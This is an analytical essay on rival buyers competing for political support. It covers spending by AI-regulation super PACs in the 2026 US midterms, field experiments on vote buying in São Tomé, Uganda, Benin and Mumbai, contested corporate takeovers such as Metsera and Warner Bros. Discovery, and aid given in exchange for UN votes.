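In the US congressional elections of November 2026, groups with opposing views on AI regulation campaigned through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists their funders and results.

| Groups | Main funders | Aim | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
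| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and its researchers | Binding safety rules for leading AI developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI companies' money a political liability | All 11 of their campaigns against candidates succeeded |

By November 6, Leading the Future and its allies had spent $27.9 million for or against candidates, and the groups favouring stricter rules had spent $44.4 million, according to Gage. AI developers, executives and investors gave far more, over $180 million, to political groups on both sides before the election, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

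Cash balances were also a poor guide to how much each side would go on to spend. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that Public First's main super PAC had only about $494,000 in cash and its Democratic arm $1.3 million, both far below the industry's balance. Fortune (2026) had put the two sides' spending at $22 million and nearly $28 million in June, so the industry's opponents spent about another $16 million after that, compared with about $6 million by the industry. Part of the money for the Democratic arm came from an affiliated nonprofit, whose funds don't appear in a super PAC's balance. Anthropic gave this nonprofit $40 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections, though a gift with that condition can still free other donors' money for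 campaigning.

The June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district came closest to a bidding war. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

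Bores finished second, although the side backing him spent nearly twice as much as the side opposing him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated a prominent opponent without electing an ally, and the result may have served mainly as a warning to other legislators. The contest looked more like an all-pay auction than a menu auction, since both sides spent their money regardless of who won.

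The two sides rarely fought over the same seat. In June, Fortune described the New York primary as the only election so far in which they had. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's explanation is that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Polls and local votes on data centres also showed this unpopularity, so his explanation seems more likely than the alternative, that the groups were avoiding one another, as the models predict for a buyer that expects to lose.

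### What the results say about money

The 11 successful campaigns by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are weaker evidence of the groups' influence than they appear. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 campaigns had only ten separate targets. Most of these targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and of the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

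Public First supported candidates from both parties. If its money had been decisive, its Republicans should have done well too, but most of them lost. The two sides also spent against each other in at least three House races in the general election. In Montana and North Carolina, Leading the Future backed the Republican, whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. In Florida, Leading the Future backed the Democrat against a Republican supported by Public First. The Republican lost all three races, so the industry-backed candidate won only in Florida. Three races are a small sample, but they suggest that party mattered much more than which side of the AI dispute supported a candidate.

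Win rates are also misleading when a group can choose its races. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for the AI groups, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending on a certain winner can still buy goodwill, but the victory is not evidence that the money changed any votes.

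Losses can be just as misleading, because groups often spend most where an ally is in trouble. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million from the two industries on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Some of the losers might have done even worse without the money, so these totals don't show that it was useless. Leading the Future made its largest general-election effort for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, spending $4.8 million according to Stan. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, says that she was not an especially strong advocate for the industry and attributes its support for her to desperation to keep its allies.

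Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In cases like this, a rival may not need to match a buyer's spending if it can make voters dislike the candidate for having the buyer's support. Guardrails Alliance openly pursued this strategy. It is much cheaper than outbidding an industry, but it works only if the public can see who is paying and already distrusts them. Voters did distrust the industry. They voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in one poll 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that larger shares named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

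A well-funded group can also influence legislators it never targets with advertisements. Sledge describes the strategy as raising a huge fund to punish opponents and reward possible allies. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress came from legislators' fear of them, and that the defeats have weakened it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's groups too, and to pass strong safety legislation in early 2027. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028, so the threat has not disappeared. If Congress passes a strict law, it will be hard to tell how much the industry's defeats contributed, because the new Democratic majorities might have passed it anyway.

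## Field experiments and surveys where several parties pay voters

American campaign groups spend their money on persuading voters. In many other countries, candidates also hand voters cash, food or drink shortly before an election. This is a form of clientelism, the exchange of private benefits for votes. Some researchers use the word only for favours that a politician hands out after winning, as in IGC's *Is vote-buying always bad for development?* Such favours resemble outcome promises, whereas cash before polling day is an up-front payment. An exchange of votes for later favours is much easier to enforce, because politicians and their supporters often deal with each other for years.

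### Paying for a vote that nobody can see

Legislators' votes are usually public, so a buyer can check how they voted, but a voter with a secret ballot can take the money and vote for someone else. Vicente (2007), in *Is Vote Buying Effective?*, quotes a voter in São Tomé and Príncipe who approved of vote buying but added, "I can vote for whoever I want."

Guardado and Wantchékon (2014), in *Do Electoral Handouts Affect Voting Behavior?*, adapt Dekel and colleagues' model to show how much ballot secrecy weakens a payment's effect. If a party pays a voter before a single election, she keeps the money however she votes, so its size doesn't affect her vote. She votes for the party only if she already prefers it or fears that it will find out how she voted and punish her.

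A party that pays at every election can also threaten to stop. Suppose the voter prefers the other party by v, the paying party has a chance m of discovering that she betrayed it, and she gives the next election a weight of β compared with this one. To keep her vote, the party has to pay at least

v × (1 − β + mβ)/(mβ)

at each election. If v is 10 and β is 0.9, a party that discovers half of all betrayals has to pay about 12. A party that discovers one in a hundred has to pay about 121.

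In this model, a voter can collect from a rival party only after the first party has dropped her. Because she has that fallback, the rival's payment adds its full amount to the price of her vote. If she can take both payments at every election, the rival's money gives her no extra reason to switch, and the price stays the same. Competition therefore raises the price of a vote only if the rival can also make its payment depend on how she votes.

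In surveys across 31 African countries, 82% of those who gave an answer thought that powerful people were unlikely to find out how they had voted. Vote buyers in São Tomé got around the secret ballot by buying identity cards, swapping ballot papers or asking for a photograph of the completed ballot. However, only 14% of people who knew someone who had been offered something for their vote mentioned such methods.

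For *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely*, Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 438 Ugandan brokers, the local people who hand out candidates' gifts. About 28% said they had cast ballots for recipients who pretended to be illiterate so that the broker could enter the booth. Almost three-quarters were confident that people who took gifts voted as agreed. Voters' answers suggest the brokers were too optimistic. About 12% of all voters surveyed said they had taken money from one candidate and voted for another, or between 28% and 43% of those who took any money.

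### Voters with more than one offer

In a survey after Benin's 2011 election, 19.8% of people said that several parties had offered them something for their vote, while 16.8% said that only one had. Some of the best-known research on vote buying, by contrast, assumes that only one party pays.

Guardado and Wantchékon's own survey covered 2,272 people in 90 Beninese villages, and 29% of them said they had received money. Those people were more likely to vote and to support one of the challengers than those who had not received any. But the differences disappeared when Guardado and Wantchékon compared similar people in the same district. A likely reason is that candidates hand out much of their money at rallies, which mostly attract people already interested in politics.

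They found no effect in Kenya either. Guardado (2018) reports similar results for Mali, Uganda and Botswana in *Do election handouts actually 'buy' votes?*. *Do gifts buy votes?*, a separate analysis of 17 African elections, found a link between gifts and votes in only six.

If competition explained why payments had so little effect, a single offer should work better than several. *Do electoral handouts affect voting behavior?* (2018), the published version of Guardado and Wantchékon's article, concludes that payments from several parties partly explain the small effects, but the evidence in the 2014 draft is weak. Most estimates of the effect of a single offer were slightly positive but too imprecise to rule out zero, and only about 200 respondents had received just one offer.

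Another possibility is that each party's payments won votes, but the gains cancelled out. Guardado thinks this unlikely, because the parties would have to match each other's payments almost exactly. That seems too strong. The surveys didn't record which party had paid, so a rough balance would hide the effect. Suppose the incumbent made 60% of the payments and the challengers made 40%, and each payment moved its recipient 10 percentage points towards the payer. On average, recipients would then be only 2 points more likely to support the incumbent, and a survey of this size couldn't distinguish that from zero.

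Turnout is a better test, because payments from rival parties should all encourage people to vote. Guardado and Wantchékon found no effect on turnout, but 93% of their survey respondents said they had voted, which left little room for an increase.

### Asking people about illegal payments

Surveys probably miss some payments, since people may not want to admit taking them. In São Tomé, Vicente didn't ask people about their own dealings because he expected them to be embarrassed. Of the respondents, 66% said they had seen vote buying in their neighbourhood, but only 38% said that anyone close to them had received an offer. Underreporting may not explain the whole gap, since many neighbours can witness one purchase.

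Under-reporting also makes payments look less effective, because some people in the group counted as unpaid have taken money. If a payment moved votes by 10 points and a fifth of those who denied receiving one were lying, the survey estimate would still be 8 points.

A list experiment lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual answers. Researchers show half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "a gift influenced my vote". Respondents say only how many statements are true of them. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.2, the sensitive statement is true of about 20% of people.

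*Survey List Experiment Details* (Kramon 2017) describes a list experiment with a national sample of 2,000 Kenyans. According to *Electoral Clientelism in Kenya*, a chapter of the same book, payments influenced the vote of about 20% of Kenyans. About 20% of those surveyed had received cash during the 2007 campaign, usually between $1 and $20. The average parliamentary candidate spent about $48,000 on handouts, three times as much as on rallies, travel and campaign materials.

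This seems to contradict Guardado and Wantchékon's finding for Kenya, but the two studies measured different things. A list experiment counts everyone who says a payment influenced them, whichever party paid, while Guardado and Wantchékon looked for a shift towards particular parties. Both results could be right if rival payments moved people in opposite directions. Some Kenyans may also have overestimated the influence of money on their own votes, or respondents to the other survey, conducted in 2011, may have misremembered the 2007 election.

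Handouts may also win over people who don't receive them. Guardado and Wantchékon cite an experiment by Kramon in which telling some Kenyans that a politician gave money to voters increased their support for him. Generosity may make a politician's other promises more believable. Comparing people who received money with neighbours who didn't would miss this effect, because both groups could see that the politician was generous.

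### Two campaigns against vote buying

Researchers can't easily assign bribes at random, but they can randomly choose where to discourage voters from honouring them. If votes then change in those places, the bribes were probably having some effect.

Vicente ran a field experiment on vote buying before São Tomé's presidential election in July 2006. His team distributed 10,000 leaflets for the electoral commission in 40 of 50 census areas and interviewed 1,034 people before and after the vote. The leaflets explained that vote buying was illegal. In person, the team told people that taking gifts mattered less than voting according to their conscience.

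People in the areas with leaflets reported only slightly less vote buying, but they were much less likely to say that it had decided votes. In the later results that Green summarises in *Brief 20*, the incumbent's support rose by nearly 4 points, the challenger's fell by about the same amount, and turnout fell by 3 to 6 points. Vicente (2014) concludes that vote buying increases participation and reduces the incumbent's advantage.

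He had expected the challenger to suffer more, because the incumbent had been buying support for years, while the challenger had entered the race in June and had to do most of his buying in the last few weeks, when the leaflets arrived. In this election, the two sides' payments did not cancel out. But an effect of 4 points would not have changed the winner, since the challenger lost by 22. With only ten areas to compare, chance differences between them could also have affected the estimate.

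Uganda's campaign was far larger and had the opposite result. Before the February 2016 general election, a coalition of civil society groups distributed leaflets, held meetings and put up posters in more than 1,400 villages, asking villagers to refuse all payments. Many villages instead resolved to "eat widely, vote wisely", meaning that people should take everyone's gifts and then vote as they liked.

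Blattman and colleagues surveyed 28,454 voters afterwards. In places without the campaign, 28% received cash from an incumbent and 15% from a challenger, and incumbents paid out about three times as much in total as challengers. In villages with the campaign, incumbents bought about as many votes as elsewhere, but challengers' gifts were worth about 20% more. Blattman and colleagues estimate that a campaign covering an entire parish reduced the president's vote share by 3.2 points and that of incumbent members of parliament by 4.2 points, although the estimates from official results are imprecise.

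They argue that incumbents' money had previously kept challengers out of many villages. Once voters felt less obliged to the incumbent, challengers could compete there. Brokers who worked for challengers described the campaign as an opportunity, and 18% of brokers said that challengers had moved into new villages. Incumbents had larger and slower organisations. Their brokers also had a reason not to warn them, since a candidate who learned that his money was no longer winning votes might send it elsewhere.

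These accounts support the idea that a rich buyer can deter a poorer one, but the formal model adds little to them. Blattman and colleagues built it after seeing the results, and it assumes that an incumbent's spending makes votes more expensive for the challenger. The campaign also made people less likely to feel close to the incumbents' parties, so incumbents might have lost some votes even without vote buying.

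Incumbents can respond to an information campaign when they know about it. For *Buying Informed Voters*, Cruz, Keefer and Labonne told voters in the Philippines before municipal elections that their mayors had development funds to spend. The candidates knew about the campaign in advance, and incumbent mayors bought more votes where it ran to make up for the support they were losing.

### Handouts as an arms race

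Simon Chauchard, a political scientist who studied elections in Mumbai in 2014 and 2017, argues that candidates keep paying voters, even if the payments win few votes, because their rivals pay too.

For example, suppose two equally popular candidates each value winning at 100, and handouts cost 10. If only one candidate pays, her chance of winning rises from 50% to 65%, so she gains 15 for a cost of 10. If her rival is already paying, matching him raises her chance from 35% to 50%, which is also worth 15. Both therefore pay, and each ends up 10 worse off with the same even chance of winning. Their bids are wasted as in an all-pay auction, except that voters receive some of the money.

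When every candidate pays voters, each may be right to keep paying even if the handouts don't change the result, because stopping would leave her rivals' handouts unmatched. This assumes that unmatched handouts win some votes, or at least that candidates believe they do. A study of elections in which everyone pays also can't show how many votes a candidate would win if she were the only one paying.

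About 80 party workers told Chauchard's team that handouts influenced very few voters, according to the BBC's *Why bribes usually don't buy votes for politicians*. In one race, the candidate who spent the most finished fourth. One politician compared cash to petrol, which a motorbike needs to run but which doesn't make it go faster. Chauchard told the BBC that a candidate who gave nothing could lose votes, and that handouts might decide a very close election.

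This evidence comes mainly from party workers' opinions, so it is good evidence of what candidates fear but weaker evidence of what would happen if one of them stopped paying. Mumbai's elections also differ from the contest in Uganda because they are crowded and hard to predict. Björkman's *Can't Buy a Vote* reports about ten candidates for each city council seat in 2012. Few serious candidates can therefore be sure enough of losing to decide against paying voters.

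### How much of the money reaches voters

Competition increases what candidates spend. In *Why Are Elections Getting More Expensive in India?*, Chauchard (2018) estimates that major candidates for Mumbai's seats in the state assembly spent between 10 million and 160 million rupees each in 2014, when the legal limit was 3.5 million. He thinks costs are rising mainly because there are more candidates and races are closer.

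Voters received only part of this money. Candidates spent between 19% and 64% of their budgets on gifts, and much of the rest on vehicles, equipment, campaign workers and crowds hired for rallies. They passed most of the gift money through local figures such as the presidents of housing societies, and party workers complained that many of these intermediaries kept it.

There is some evidence that competition also raises the price of a vote. In São Tomé, people reported higher prices in areas where earlier elections had been close. The typical price in the presidential election was about $4, when the average income was about $100 a month. But close areas probably also have more undecided voters, who would attract even a lone buyer.

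Uganda offers a better test because the campaign's locations were chosen at random. If incumbents' payments stayed the same, the extra money from challengers raised the total voters received by only about 5%. Voters may have gained more from the closer contest. In the school year after the election, test scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations at primary schools near the polling stations the campaign had covered. Blattman and colleagues suggest this was because politicians who faced more competition worked harder. By the 2021 election, the president's vote share in those places was no different from elsewhere.

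## Records of rival bids for the same company

Takeovers are one of the few settings where rivals bid legally and publicly for a large group's support. A company can have many thousands of shareholders, and a buyer usually needs the holders of a majority of the shares to agree. Researchers can measure the premium, which is the amount a bidder pays above the market price from before anyone bid. Losing bids often become public too, which rarely happens with bribes. Takeovers differ from vote buying in that a bidder gets the shares under an enforceable contract, while a candidate who pays for a secret vote can't check that she got it.

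A takeover bid works much like an outcome promise, because the bidder normally pays only if the deal goes through. Takeovers therefore offer a rough test of Dekel and colleagues' model, in which the winner has to promise about as much as the loser was prepared to spend.

### Why shareholders hold out

Having many owners can make a company hard to buy even without a rival. Suppose a badly run company's shares trade at $10, and a buyer could make them worth $15 by replacing the managers. If the buyer offers $12, a small shareholder who expects the bid to succeed will prefer to keep a share that will soon be worth $15. If everyone reasons this way, nobody sells. Shareholders would sell at $15, but then the buyer would gain nothing. Grossman and Hart (1980) described this hold-out problem in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*.

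In Dal Bó's three-penny scheme, members who know that their own vote won't matter sell it for almost nothing. In a takeover, shareholders who believe that their own decision won't matter refuse to sell, because they benefit from the takeover if they keep their shares. They are like the legislators in Iaryczower and Oliveros's model who wait for others to back a good plan.

Grossman and Hart considered company charters that would let the buyer exclude remaining shareholders from part of the gain. A buyer with a large enough majority can also force the others to sell. Shareholders who expect to get $12 either way have no reason to wait. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan propose a solution that closely resembles US takeover law. Many deals avoid the problem by holding a shareholder vote on a merger. If the majority approves, those who voted no can ask a court to set a fair price, but they can't keep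 their shares.

### Buying shares before bidding

A buyer can also profit from a toehold, a stake it already owns when it makes its bid. If it owns a tenth of the company in the example, it gains $5 on each of those shares even if it pays $15 for all the others.

Bulow, Huang and Klemperer (1998) show in *Toeholds and Takeovers* that even a small toehold can give a bidder a large advantage over a rival. Suppose X and Y bid openly until one drops out, and X already owns 5% of the company. If Y wins, X sells its shares to Y at the final price, so X has a reason to bid a little more than it thinks the company is worth.

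This effect is small by itself. But suppose the company would be worth the same to either bidder, and each has only part of the information about it. Y knows that X is bidding aggressively, so if X drops out, X's information must be quite bad and Y has probably paid too much. Y therefore bids more cautiously and drops out even when its own information is fairly good. X then has less reason to worry about overpaying and can bid higher still.

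In Bulow and colleagues' main example, a share is worth the sum of two amounts. X knows one and Y knows the other. Each amount is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, so a share is worth $100 on average. The table applies their formulas to several pairs of stakes.

| X's stake | Y's stake | X's chance of winning | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% | $67 |
| 5% | None | 100% | $52 |
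| 5% | 1% | 83% | $63 |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | $73 |

When only X has a stake, the average price falls by $15 and Y never wins. When both have 5%, the price is higher than with no stakes, because both bidders would gain from selling at a high price. The other shareholders may therefore benefit from helping the weaker bidder. If the stakes are 5% and 1%, the company could give Y enough free shares to match X, and the other shareholders would still be about 11% better off.

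The model probably overstates the effect of a toehold, a stake in the target that a bidder already owns. Bulow and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results are quantitatively implausible, because real companies are rarely worth exactly the same to every bidder. A drugmaker that can sell a target's product through its own sales force has a reason to bid that doesn't depend on what its rival knows, so a toehold matters less. The studies that Bulow and colleagues cite find that toeholds increase a bidder's chance of winning, but disagree about whether they raise or lower the price.

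Toeholds are less common than their usefulness would suggest. About half of the first bidders had one in Betton and Eckbo's sample of 1,353 US takeover attempts between 1971 and 1990. But Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn (2008) found in a larger sample of about 10,000 bids that toeholds were rare, except in hostile bids, which the target's board opposes. They argue that a toehold can antagonise the board and make it refuse to negotiate. A small stake isn't worth that risk, so a bidder should buy either a large stake or none. They estimate that the smallest worthwhile stake averages as much as 9%. A stake that large is also hard to buy quietly, since bidders have to disclose their stakes, and a leak can push up the price before the bid.

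### Deterring a rival or inviting one

A bidder can also deter rivals with a high first offer. In Fishman's *A Theory of Preemptive Takeover Bidding* (1988), a bidder can pay for information about the target after the bidding has begun. Suppose a target's shares are worth 100 in total, and a potential rival would have to spend 3 to find out whether to bid. If the first bidder offers 105, the rival might expect a 40% chance of winning and gaining 10. This is worth 4 on average, more than the cost of investigating, so the rival investigates. If the first bidder offers 125, the rival can infer that the target is worth more than 125 to that bidder. The rival might then put its own chance of winning at 20%, which is worth only 2 on average, and stay out.

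In Dekel and colleagues' legislature game, the stronger buyer deters its rival without paying anything because each knows the other's limits. In a takeover, the first bidder has to pay the shareholders more to show how highly it values the company, so shareholders can benefit from a rival that never bids. Fishman (1989) adds, in *Preemptive Bidding and the Role of the Medium of Exchange in Acquisitions*, that a cash offer can signal a high valuation and deter rivals. Opening bids tend to be much higher than the target's recent peak price, according to *A Theory of Costly Sequential Bidding* in the Review of Finance. This fits the theory that first bidders bid high to deter rivals, but they may also do so because they expect the board to reject anything less.

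A target that dislikes its first bidder can look for a friendlier one, known as a white knight. The target may sell the white knight cheap shares, or promise it a fee if it loses, to make bidding worthwhile. Bulow and colleagues mention the options granted to US Steel when it bid for Marathon Oil, and to the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts when it bid for Borden. These payments can strengthen competition by bringing in a second bidder, but they can also end it, since anyone else then has to beat the white knight's offer by enough to cover the cost of the payments.

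### What a second bidder does to the price

*Corporate Takeovers* (1988) compared takeover targets that had one bidder with targets that had several. Just after the first bid, shareholders in the two groups had earned similar returns. After a second bid, shareholders in the targets with several bidders had earned significantly more. Investors therefore don't seem to have expected more from those targets at the start, which makes it more likely that the second bid raised the price. But a rival bid can also reveal that a company is worth more than investors thought.

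The winning bidder seems to pay for much of the target's extra gain from rival bids. Bradley, Desai and Kim (1988), in *Synergistic gains from corporate acquisitions*, found that competition between bidders raised the target's returns and lowered the buyer's. Buyers' shareholders generally only about break even in takeovers, so a contest may leave them little.

Most first bids in Betton and Eckbo's sample, 845 of 1,353, faced no public challenge. But some of those bidders probably offered more because they feared a rival, or had already outbid one in private. Comparing contested and uncontested bids may therefore underestimate how much shareholders gain from competition.

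### Pfizer and Novo Nordisk bid for Metsera

In September 2025 Pfizer agreed to buy Metsera, a New York company developing obesity drugs, for $47.50 a share in cash, plus up to $22.50 more if the drugs reached certain milestones. The shares had last traded at about $33. The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk then made a rival offer.

| Date in 2025 | Bidder | Maximum offer per share |
|---|---|---|
| September | Pfizer | $70.00 |
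| October 30 | Novo Nordisk | $77.75 |
| November 4 | Novo Nordisk | $86.20 |
| November 5 | Pfizer | $86.20 |
| November 6 | Novo Nordisk | $86.25 |
| November 7 | Pfizer | $86.25 |

By November 4, Pfizer had also raised its offer, though by less than Novo, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Pfizer, Novo Nordisk Battle for Obesity Drug Specialist Metsera* (2025). Pfizer's contract gave it four business days to improve its terms after a better bid.

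Novo's main difficulty was competition law, since it already sold obesity drugs and was trying to buy a future competitor. It therefore split its offer into two steps (Metsera, 2025). Novo would first pay $56.50 a share for non-voting stock representing half the company, and Metsera would pass this cash to its shareholders ten days later. Novo would buy the rest only if shareholders and regulators approved. Shareholders would thus get most of their money before regulators had ruled on the takeover.

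Bloomberg's *Novo’s Novel GLP-1 Bid Failed But That’s Not the Point* (2025) argues that this structure would have helped Novo whatever the regulators decided. If they approved the deal, Pfizer would lose Metsera, and if they blocked it, Novo would still have some influence over Metsera's drugs. Pfizer (2025) sued, accusing Novo of paying Metsera and its controlling shareholders to let it take over and possibly "kill" a young competitor. In a separate case, a Delaware judge refused to temporarily block Novo's bid.

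US antitrust officials had already cleared Pfizer's offer. During the bidding, the Federal Trade Commission warned Metsera and Novo that their proposed deal might break the law. The Spokesman-Review reported that people involved had told Bloomberg News it was unusual for the agency to intervene at this stage. Metsera's board then chose Pfizer, saying that Novo's first payment might never arrive or that someone might challenge it later. Novo withdrew the next day, and its chief executive, Mike Doustdar, said that not doing a deal was better than doing one with bad returns.

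The final offers had the same maximum value, so legal risk could easily have decided the contest. But Pfizer offered more up front, $7.6 billion against Novo's $7.2 billion according to PMLive, so the board might have preferred its bid anyway. The FTC probably also limited what shareholders received, since Pfizer had less reason to keep raising its bid once Novo's looked legally risky.

Shareholders still gained a lot from Novo's bids. Pfizer's cash payment rose from $47.50 to $65.60 a share, so the guaranteed premium more than doubled, from about $14 to about $32. The maximum milestone payment fell slightly, from $22.50 to $20.65. Pfizer may have little profit left. RTÉ quotes the analyst Courtney Breen as saying that to justify the price, Pfizer would have to assume revenue of $11 billion by 2040, nearly double Metsera's own projections.

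### Paramount and Netflix bid for Warner Bros. Discovery

Paramount's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives Paramount's account of its bidding for Warner Bros. Discovery, which began before there was a public rival. Warner's shares closed at $12.54 on September 10, 2025, the day before news of Paramount's interest broke. Paramount offered $19 a share that month, then raised its offer to $22 and then to $23.50. With the second offer, it proposed that Warner's chief executive, David Zaslav, help lead the combined company. Warner's board rejected all three because it preferred its own plan to split the company in two.

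After the third rejection, Warner invited other bids. Paramount raised its offer to $25.50 a share, then $26.50 and, on December 4, $30, but Warner signed a deal with Netflix that day. By February, Netflix was offering $27.75 a share in cash for Warner's studios and streaming business, and Warner's shareholders would also get shares in the cable networks. One analysis by Warner's advisers valued the networks at $0.72 to $1.65 a share, which would have made Paramount's bid the better one. The board relied on other methods that gave the networks higher values.

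The board also doubted that Paramount could deliver the money. At one point Paramount planned to raise $24 billion from three Gulf state funds, which caused concern about its financing and a possible US review of foreign investment. In response, the family of Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, and the investment firm RedBird guaranteed the money, and the Gulf funds gave up any say in running the company.

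In February 2026 Paramount raised its bid for Warner Bros. to $31 a share. World Screen's *Netflix Declines to Raise Offer for Warner Bros. Acquisition* reports that it also promised $7 billion, or about $2.70 per Warner share, if regulators blocked the deal. Paramount also agreed to pay the $2.8 billion that Warner owed Netflix for cancelling their agreement, which brought Paramount's cost to about $32 a share. Netflix had four business days to respond but withdrew within hours. Netflix's shares rose by around 10%, according to Communicate, which suggests that investors thought winning would have cost too much. Netflix ended up with $2.8 billion, whereas the loser of an all-pay auction still has to pay its bid.

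Paramount's $23.50 offer, made before Warner opened a formal auction, already included about three-fifths of the final premium. Paramount may have expected rivals, but it also had to offer more than shareholders could hope to gain from the planned split. A group with a good alternative can therefore get a high price even from a lone buyer. After Netflix signed, Paramount raised its price by only $1 a share, and much of the improvement in its offer came from its guarantees.

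Competition law affected the choice of winner less than in Metsera's case. The US Department of Justice concluded that Paramount's purchase was unlikely to harm competition, and the European Commission approved it in July 2026. California and 11 other states sued to block it, but the deal closed in October at about $31.02 a share. The combined company began with $82 billion of debt (Dina, 2026, *Skydance closes Warner Bros deal and will merge its streaming apps*). It is too early to tell whether Paramount overpaid.

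### How buying political support differs

Both contests support the prediction that open bidding produces a high price when buyers promise payments that depend on the outcome. But both contests depended on enforceable offers. Metsera's board could show Pfizer a written bid from Novo, and Pfizer had good reason to believe it. A legislator who claims to have a higher secret offer may be bluffing, and no court will make either buyer pay. A secret rival bid should therefore raise the price of a vote by less than a public rival bid raises the price of a share.

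A company's board can reject a bid and run an auction on behalf of all the shareholders. Voters have nobody who can sell their votes as a block. A party leader can sometimes sell legislators' votes this way, as Rasmusen and Ramseyer point out, but may keep much of the money.

Takeover bidders generally have to offer all shareholders the same terms, and in both contests even shareholders who opposed the deal got the full price. A buyer of votes can pay just enough members to win and give the others nothing, though they too must live with the result. Most of any harm can also fall on the public, whereas the new owner of a company loses money if it runs the company badly. This protects only against harm to the company itself. If Novo had bought Metsera to suppress its drugs, as Pfizer alleged, Metsera's shareholders would have been well paid and patients would have suffered.

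Toeholds, which are shares in the target that a bidder already owns, have no close equivalent in vote buying. A bidder with a toehold bids aggressively because it collects part of what a rival pays, but a lobby gets nothing when a rival buys one of its friendly legislators. Pre-emptive offers are more likely to have an equivalent, since a potential buyer of votes, like a potential buyer of a company, has to spend time and money before it can bid. But a high offer deters only rivals who hear about it, and a briber usually wants to keep it secret.

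The law favoured one bidder in the contest for Metsera, and it can also favour one buyer in politics. In India, for example, governing parties can offer defectors legal protection that their rivals can't.

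## Records of rival powers courting the same state

A government that sells its diplomatic support can usually sell it again, because no court can hold it to the deal. Foreign powers offer aid, loans, trade and protection in exchange for this support. The country's leader makes the deal, but everyone else may suffer the consequences.

### What a leader sells

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2007), in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions*, model deals in which a donor gives aid in return for a policy concession, such as a military base or a vote at the United Nations. The leaders on both sides want to stay in office, and each needs the support of a "winning coalition" to do so. The recipient's leader will agree only if the aid lets him compensate his coalition for the harm the concession does them.

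If a foreign base does each citizen $100 of harm, a dictator who depends on 1,000 officers could compensate them with $100,000. An elected leader who depends on two million voters would need $200 million. In *A Political Economy of Aid* (2009), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that aid deals benefit the leaders of both countries and harm the recipient's citizens, but not the donor's.

*Competition and Collaboration in Aid-for-Policy Deals* (2016) extends the analysis from one donor to several. In a simple example, donor X values a base in the leader's country at 50, and the leader needs 10 to compensate his supporters. Without a rival, X pays 10. If donor Y would spend up to 30 to keep the base out, X has to pay 40. The citizens get the base either way, and the extra 30 goes to the leader and his supporters. If Y would spend up to 45, X would have to pay 55, which is more than the base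 is worth to it. Y then wins by paying about 40, and the citizens avoid the base. If Y also wants the base, the two donors can split the original 10, as lobbies with the same aim can.

### Aid for votes on the Security Council

Ten of the 15 members of the UN Security Council serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this rotation to test whether the United States pays for votes. They compared the aid developing countries received while on the council with the aid the same countries received at other times, using US data from 1946 to 2001.

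A seat on the UN Security Council raised a country's US aid by 59% and its UN aid by 8%. US aid was no higher in the year before a country was elected to the council, rose in the election year and fell back soon after the term ended. In the years when the council was most in the news, US aid to members rose by almost 170%, while in the quietest years it didn't rise at all. Countries campaign for seats years ahead and can't know whether a crisis will come during their term, so this pattern is good evidence that donors were paying for influence on the council.

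The size of the effect is much less certain. Given the standard error, the increase in the busiest years could be anywhere from about 14% to more than 500%. US aid in the data averages $26 million a year, so a 59% increase would be worth about $16 million.

*Buying Votes and International Organizations*, by Axel Dreher and co-authors, examined how the members voted from 1960 to 2015, which Kuziemko and Werker had not done. It found that US allies received more bilateral aid when they voted with the United States, while less friendly countries that did so received loans from the International Monetary Fund. Members that voted against the United States received neither reward. Dreher and co-authors argue that the US government uses the IMF where American voters would object to direct aid.

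Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) also found that US aid bought votes in the UN General Assembly, using data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. Carter and Stone (2010) point out that donors may instead prefer to help countries that already agree with them, and that explanation is harder to rule out here.

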